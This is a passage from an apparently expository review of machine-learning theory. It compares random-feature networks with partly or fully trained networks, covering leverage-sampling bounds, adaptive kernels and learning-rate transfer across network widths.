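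NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that gradient descent fails on typical data sets. In simulations with 30 inputs, 150 samples and a single ReLU neuron as the target, smaller values of p gave lower test error but needed more random neurons. For p = 1, the error had not settled at any width that was feasible to simulate.

### Networks with a few trainable neurons

He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, ask how much one gains by training only a share P of the neurons. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with kernel eigenvalues of order k^(−α). With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared approximation error is at most of order

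[(P/m₁ + (1 − P)/m₀) N/ln(N/δ)]^(−α)

for every target of norm one in the kernel's function space. The constants m₀ and m₁ measure how badly the fixed and trainable neurons' distributions under-sample the neurons with high leverage. If m₀ is much larger than m₁, a small P removes most of the bound's excess.

For example, with ReLU neurons with biases, inputs on the sphere in five dimensions and initial biases ten times too large, training 4.1% of the neurons achieves 90% of the total reduction in the bound. This assumes a generous m₀ of about 68. The paper's own estimates put the actual mismatch between 17 and 34 for small penalties, which raises the share to 8–16%.

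He and colleagues draw the theorem's "trainable" neurons from the leverage distribution instead of training them, and they use the same draw for every target. The result therefore extends the earlier theory of leverage sampling to a mixture of two distributions. Its upper bound holds for networks with trainable neurons, but it doesn't capture adaptation to a particular target. The function space also excludes a ReLU neuron whose crease crosses the sphere, which is the kind of target for which training helps most.

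The experiments do train the neurons. He and colleagues fitted fully connected networks with up to 15 layers to functions of one or two variables, and separately tested two-layer networks in five dimensions. In most of the deeper networks, training loss fell steeply at small P. When a five-layer tanh network of width 64 was fitted to one target, training 1/32 of the neurons achieved 99.5% of the reduction in loss, although the loss was still about 42 times that of the fully trained network.

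In a six-layer network with 32 trainable neurons in each hidden layer, adding 224 frozen neurons per layer lowered the training loss by 94%. Some of this reduction may come from the extra weights that connect the trained neurons to the added ones. All these results concern training loss, so they don't show whether partly trained networks generalise better.

### Finite width when the kernel adapts

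A network that learns features can still have a kernel as its infinite-width limit, but the kernel then depends on the labels. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive two such kernels, one for long training with added noise and one for training with weight decay. For squared loss, both give the usual kernel ridge regression formula, with the adapted kernel in place of the fixed one.

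In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs and labels scaled to length one, the change in the kernel has a simple form. Let c be the kernel's strength in the direction of the labels, and g the strength of feature learning. As the noise in training goes to zero, the formula for c becomes

c = 1 + g²/c.

A frozen network has g = 0 and c = 1. At g = 1, c is 1.62, so the trained kernel fits the labels more easily than the initial one.

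The derivations use methods from statistical physics and describe the infinite-width limit, while the evidence for finite networks comes from experiments. For a two-layer network with 5,000 neurons per layer, trained on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, the adapted kernel predicted the outputs well with weight decay, but the kernel formula failed without it. Lauditi and colleagues also found good agreement for a five-layer ReLU network and for convolutional networks about 1,000 units wide. The adapted kernels had lower test loss than fixed kernels on larger samples, though fixed kernels could do better on small ones.

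Agreement at one or two widths doesn't establish how fast the gap closes. The mean-field bound described earlier gives a rate, but it is weak for long training. The fixed-kernel bounds are harder to carry over because training makes every neuron depend on the others and on the labels.

### Tuning on a narrow network

Engineers often tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, relying on the maximal update parametrisation. This scales initial weights and learning rates so that the features keep changing by a similar amount at every width. The large step of Ba and colleagues has this scaling. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) ask when reusing the learning rate saves computation.

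The loss gap is the difference between the best loss at width N and the best loss at infinite width. The transfer cost is the extra loss from using the setting tuned at width N in the infinitely wide network. Suppose the loss gap shrinks like N^(−a) and the best setting approaches its limit like N^(−b). If the infinite-width loss curves upwards around its minimum, the transfer cost shrinks like N^(−2b). For large budgets, transfer then provably beats tuning at full width exactly when b > a/2.

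Random-feature ridge regression meets this condition when one tunes the penalty. On a fixed sample with a positive penalty, the 1/N correction to the average risk varies smoothly with λ. The best λ therefore shifts by order 1/N, so a = b = 1 and the transfer cost is of order 1/N². The formula of Defilippis and colleagues gives these values for the example with 1,000 equal eigenvalues and 100 samples, now with noise variance 0.1:

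| N | Best λ | Loss gap | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 185 | 0.0076 | 0.0006 |
| ∞ | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the width tenfold reduces the loss gap about sixfold and the extra loss from using the infinite-width penalty about 36-fold. At N = 10,000, the best penalty is still almost twice its infinite-width limit, but using the limit instead adds very little loss.

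Networks that learn features needn't behave this way. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks, with the maximal update parametrisation, on a target that depends on a few directions. The best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192, and beyond that width the rate tuned on narrower networks was clearly worse.

One conjecture for why the best learning rate usually transfers across widths is that a few directions of each weight update produce most of the fall in loss and hardly depend on width. These directions would determine the best learning rate, while the many remaining directions would account for the advantage of wider networks. In experiments with Llama-style transformers of several widths, the loss reduction from the leading directions stayed nearly constant, while the reduction from the rest grew with width. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the loss reduction was spread over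 many more directions. The comparison with random features is only an analogy, because the condition b > a/2 comes from a theorem about random features and nobody has proved that transformers satisfy it.

### From these models to practical networks

The closest practical match for the frozen-feature theory is a pretrained network whose output layer is refitted on new data. Refitting is ordinary ridge regression on the pretrained features, but the 1/N law may not hold because pretrained neurons are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

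For networks trained from scratch, the theorems support the claim that closeness between frozen features and their kernel limit doesn't bound what training the first layer can achieve, even in two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. None of the theorems covers a transformer trained on text. Even if a transformer's loss approached its limit like 1/N, that wouldn't show that the transformer behaves like a random-feature network, because mean-field networks with adapted neurons can converge at the same rate.

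A more direct test is to fit two ridge regressions to the same training data, one on the network's initial features and one on its linearised features. If the trained network predicts much better than both, a bound on the frozen network's finite-width gap doesn't explain the trained network's performance.
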